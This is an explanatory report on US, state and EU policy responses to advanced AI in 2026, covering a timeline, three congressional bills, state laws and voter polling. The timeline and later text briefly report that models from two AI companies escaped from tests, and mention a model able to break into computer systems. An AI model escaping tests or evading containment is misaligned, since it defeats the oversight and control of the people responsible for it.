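| 4 June | Two members of Congress release a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| June | The US government restricts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release on 9 June |
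| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models escaped from tests |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a plan to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| Early December | Three major bills on advanced AI are before Congress |

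Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in the Trump administration to Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems. Officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state laws. They changed course after a company showed them the model, and there is no sign that voters had asked them to. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order against Fable 5, which the government lifted within a month.

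Coxon did not sway Trump, who called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House then left for the election campaign. Trump's administration nevertheless kept increasing its control over AI companies, evidently because of the danger of hacking. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had given AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

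State laws on the most powerful AI systems also came from a small number of people, and most of the debate was among legislators, safety groups, academics and company lobbyists. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes, and asked a panel of academics for advice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later bills in California, New York and Michigan put less weight on liability and more on openness, requiring large developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing risks. California, New York and Illinois had such laws by September 2026.

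Voters helped less directly, because few of them objected. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Encode AI gives the example of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and later won a race for the state senate.

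### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
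| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require a certain level of human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, and the bill has only one Republican sponsor.

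The clearest sign of political pressure is that none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, and consumer groups attacked this part, while software industry associations supported the draft.

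The election may have changed the bargaining over AI legislation more than it changed anyone's mind about AI. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan needed her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and a limit on state laws was part of their compromise. After November she could expect a Democratic majority, and Obernolte isn't formally on her revised bill. Voters made this shift possible, but most of them voted on prices and the war.

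The companies also helped shape the agenda. Their leaders asked for a slower pace in September, and a bill to regulate the pace appeared in December. It is hard to tell whether its drafters were responding to Amodei, Coxon or the polls, since all three agreed by then. This agreement had not yet produced a federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the package had reached the House floor. The three December proposals had not yet been voted on at all.

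### Europe had a draft ready

The European Union reacted to ChatGPT much faster, because it was already writing a law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended mostly on how people used a system, for example to choose job applicants. Those rules didn't fit a chatbot with thousands of possible uses, and the EU "scrambled to modify" the act after such models appeared, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

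In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its draft of the AI Act. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral. Under a compromise reached in December, every developer of a general-purpose model would have to publish some information about it, and developers of the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The act came into force in August 2024.

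ChatGPT drew attention to AI, and the response came from legislators, officials and companies. There was no mass campaign, and Europeans had not made AI a leading election issue. As Drexler had predicted, people in a hurry took up the proposal that was already available. In Brussels that was a product-safety law, so Europe used it to regulate powerful AI.

### Which stakes did people respond to?

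The early writers expected people to recognize that machines could outthink them. Those who believe this has happened can point to Coxon, whose message about human extinction spread further than any complaint about homework or electricity. Lambert had expected some group of outsiders to take up AI safety eventually, but was struck that they took up one of its most extreme claims. Ideas once confined to small mailing lists have also reached Congress, where Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and another bill would restrain machines that improve machines.

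Even the fear of losing jobs can support this side. Vinge listed machines taking over skilled work among the symptoms of the approaching singularity. A young graduate who thinks AI will take the job she trained for has noticed one of those symptoms. It might also mean something larger, but that doesn't make her wrong about what it means for her.

The argument that people cared more about local effects than about superhuman AI rests on what they did. They voted on data centres, and campaigns bought $173 million of advertisements because they thought the issue would win votes. Those campaigns were about noise, water, the environment and electricity bills. Voters acting on a fear of superhuman AI would have cared little where a company put its computers, because blocking a site in Ohio does not stop a model from being trained in Malaysia, where Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its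 data centres. After Coxon's post, Maxime Fournes, who runs the campaign group PauseAI, told supporters that this was the kind of chance they had dreamed of. He wanted a global treaty, but the voters who turned out against AI companies eight weeks later were mostly deciding planning questions.

One poll comes close to testing the two views directly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, and 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all the voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did.

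About 7 percent of the people who thought AI would probably kill everyone made it a top political issue, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. Because these percentages are so small, rounding could change the gap between them, but the gap would still be small.

The poll came before the escapes, the resignation and the election, and the believers may have become more consistent since. Voters who think no party has a plan might sensibly choose issues on which their vote could make a difference, and some of the 27 percent probably meant little more than that AI worried them. But in June 2026 the people who expected the worst were still mostly worried about the same things as everyone else. If visible stakes had produced the understanding that the early writers hoped for, those people should have stood out from their neighbours.
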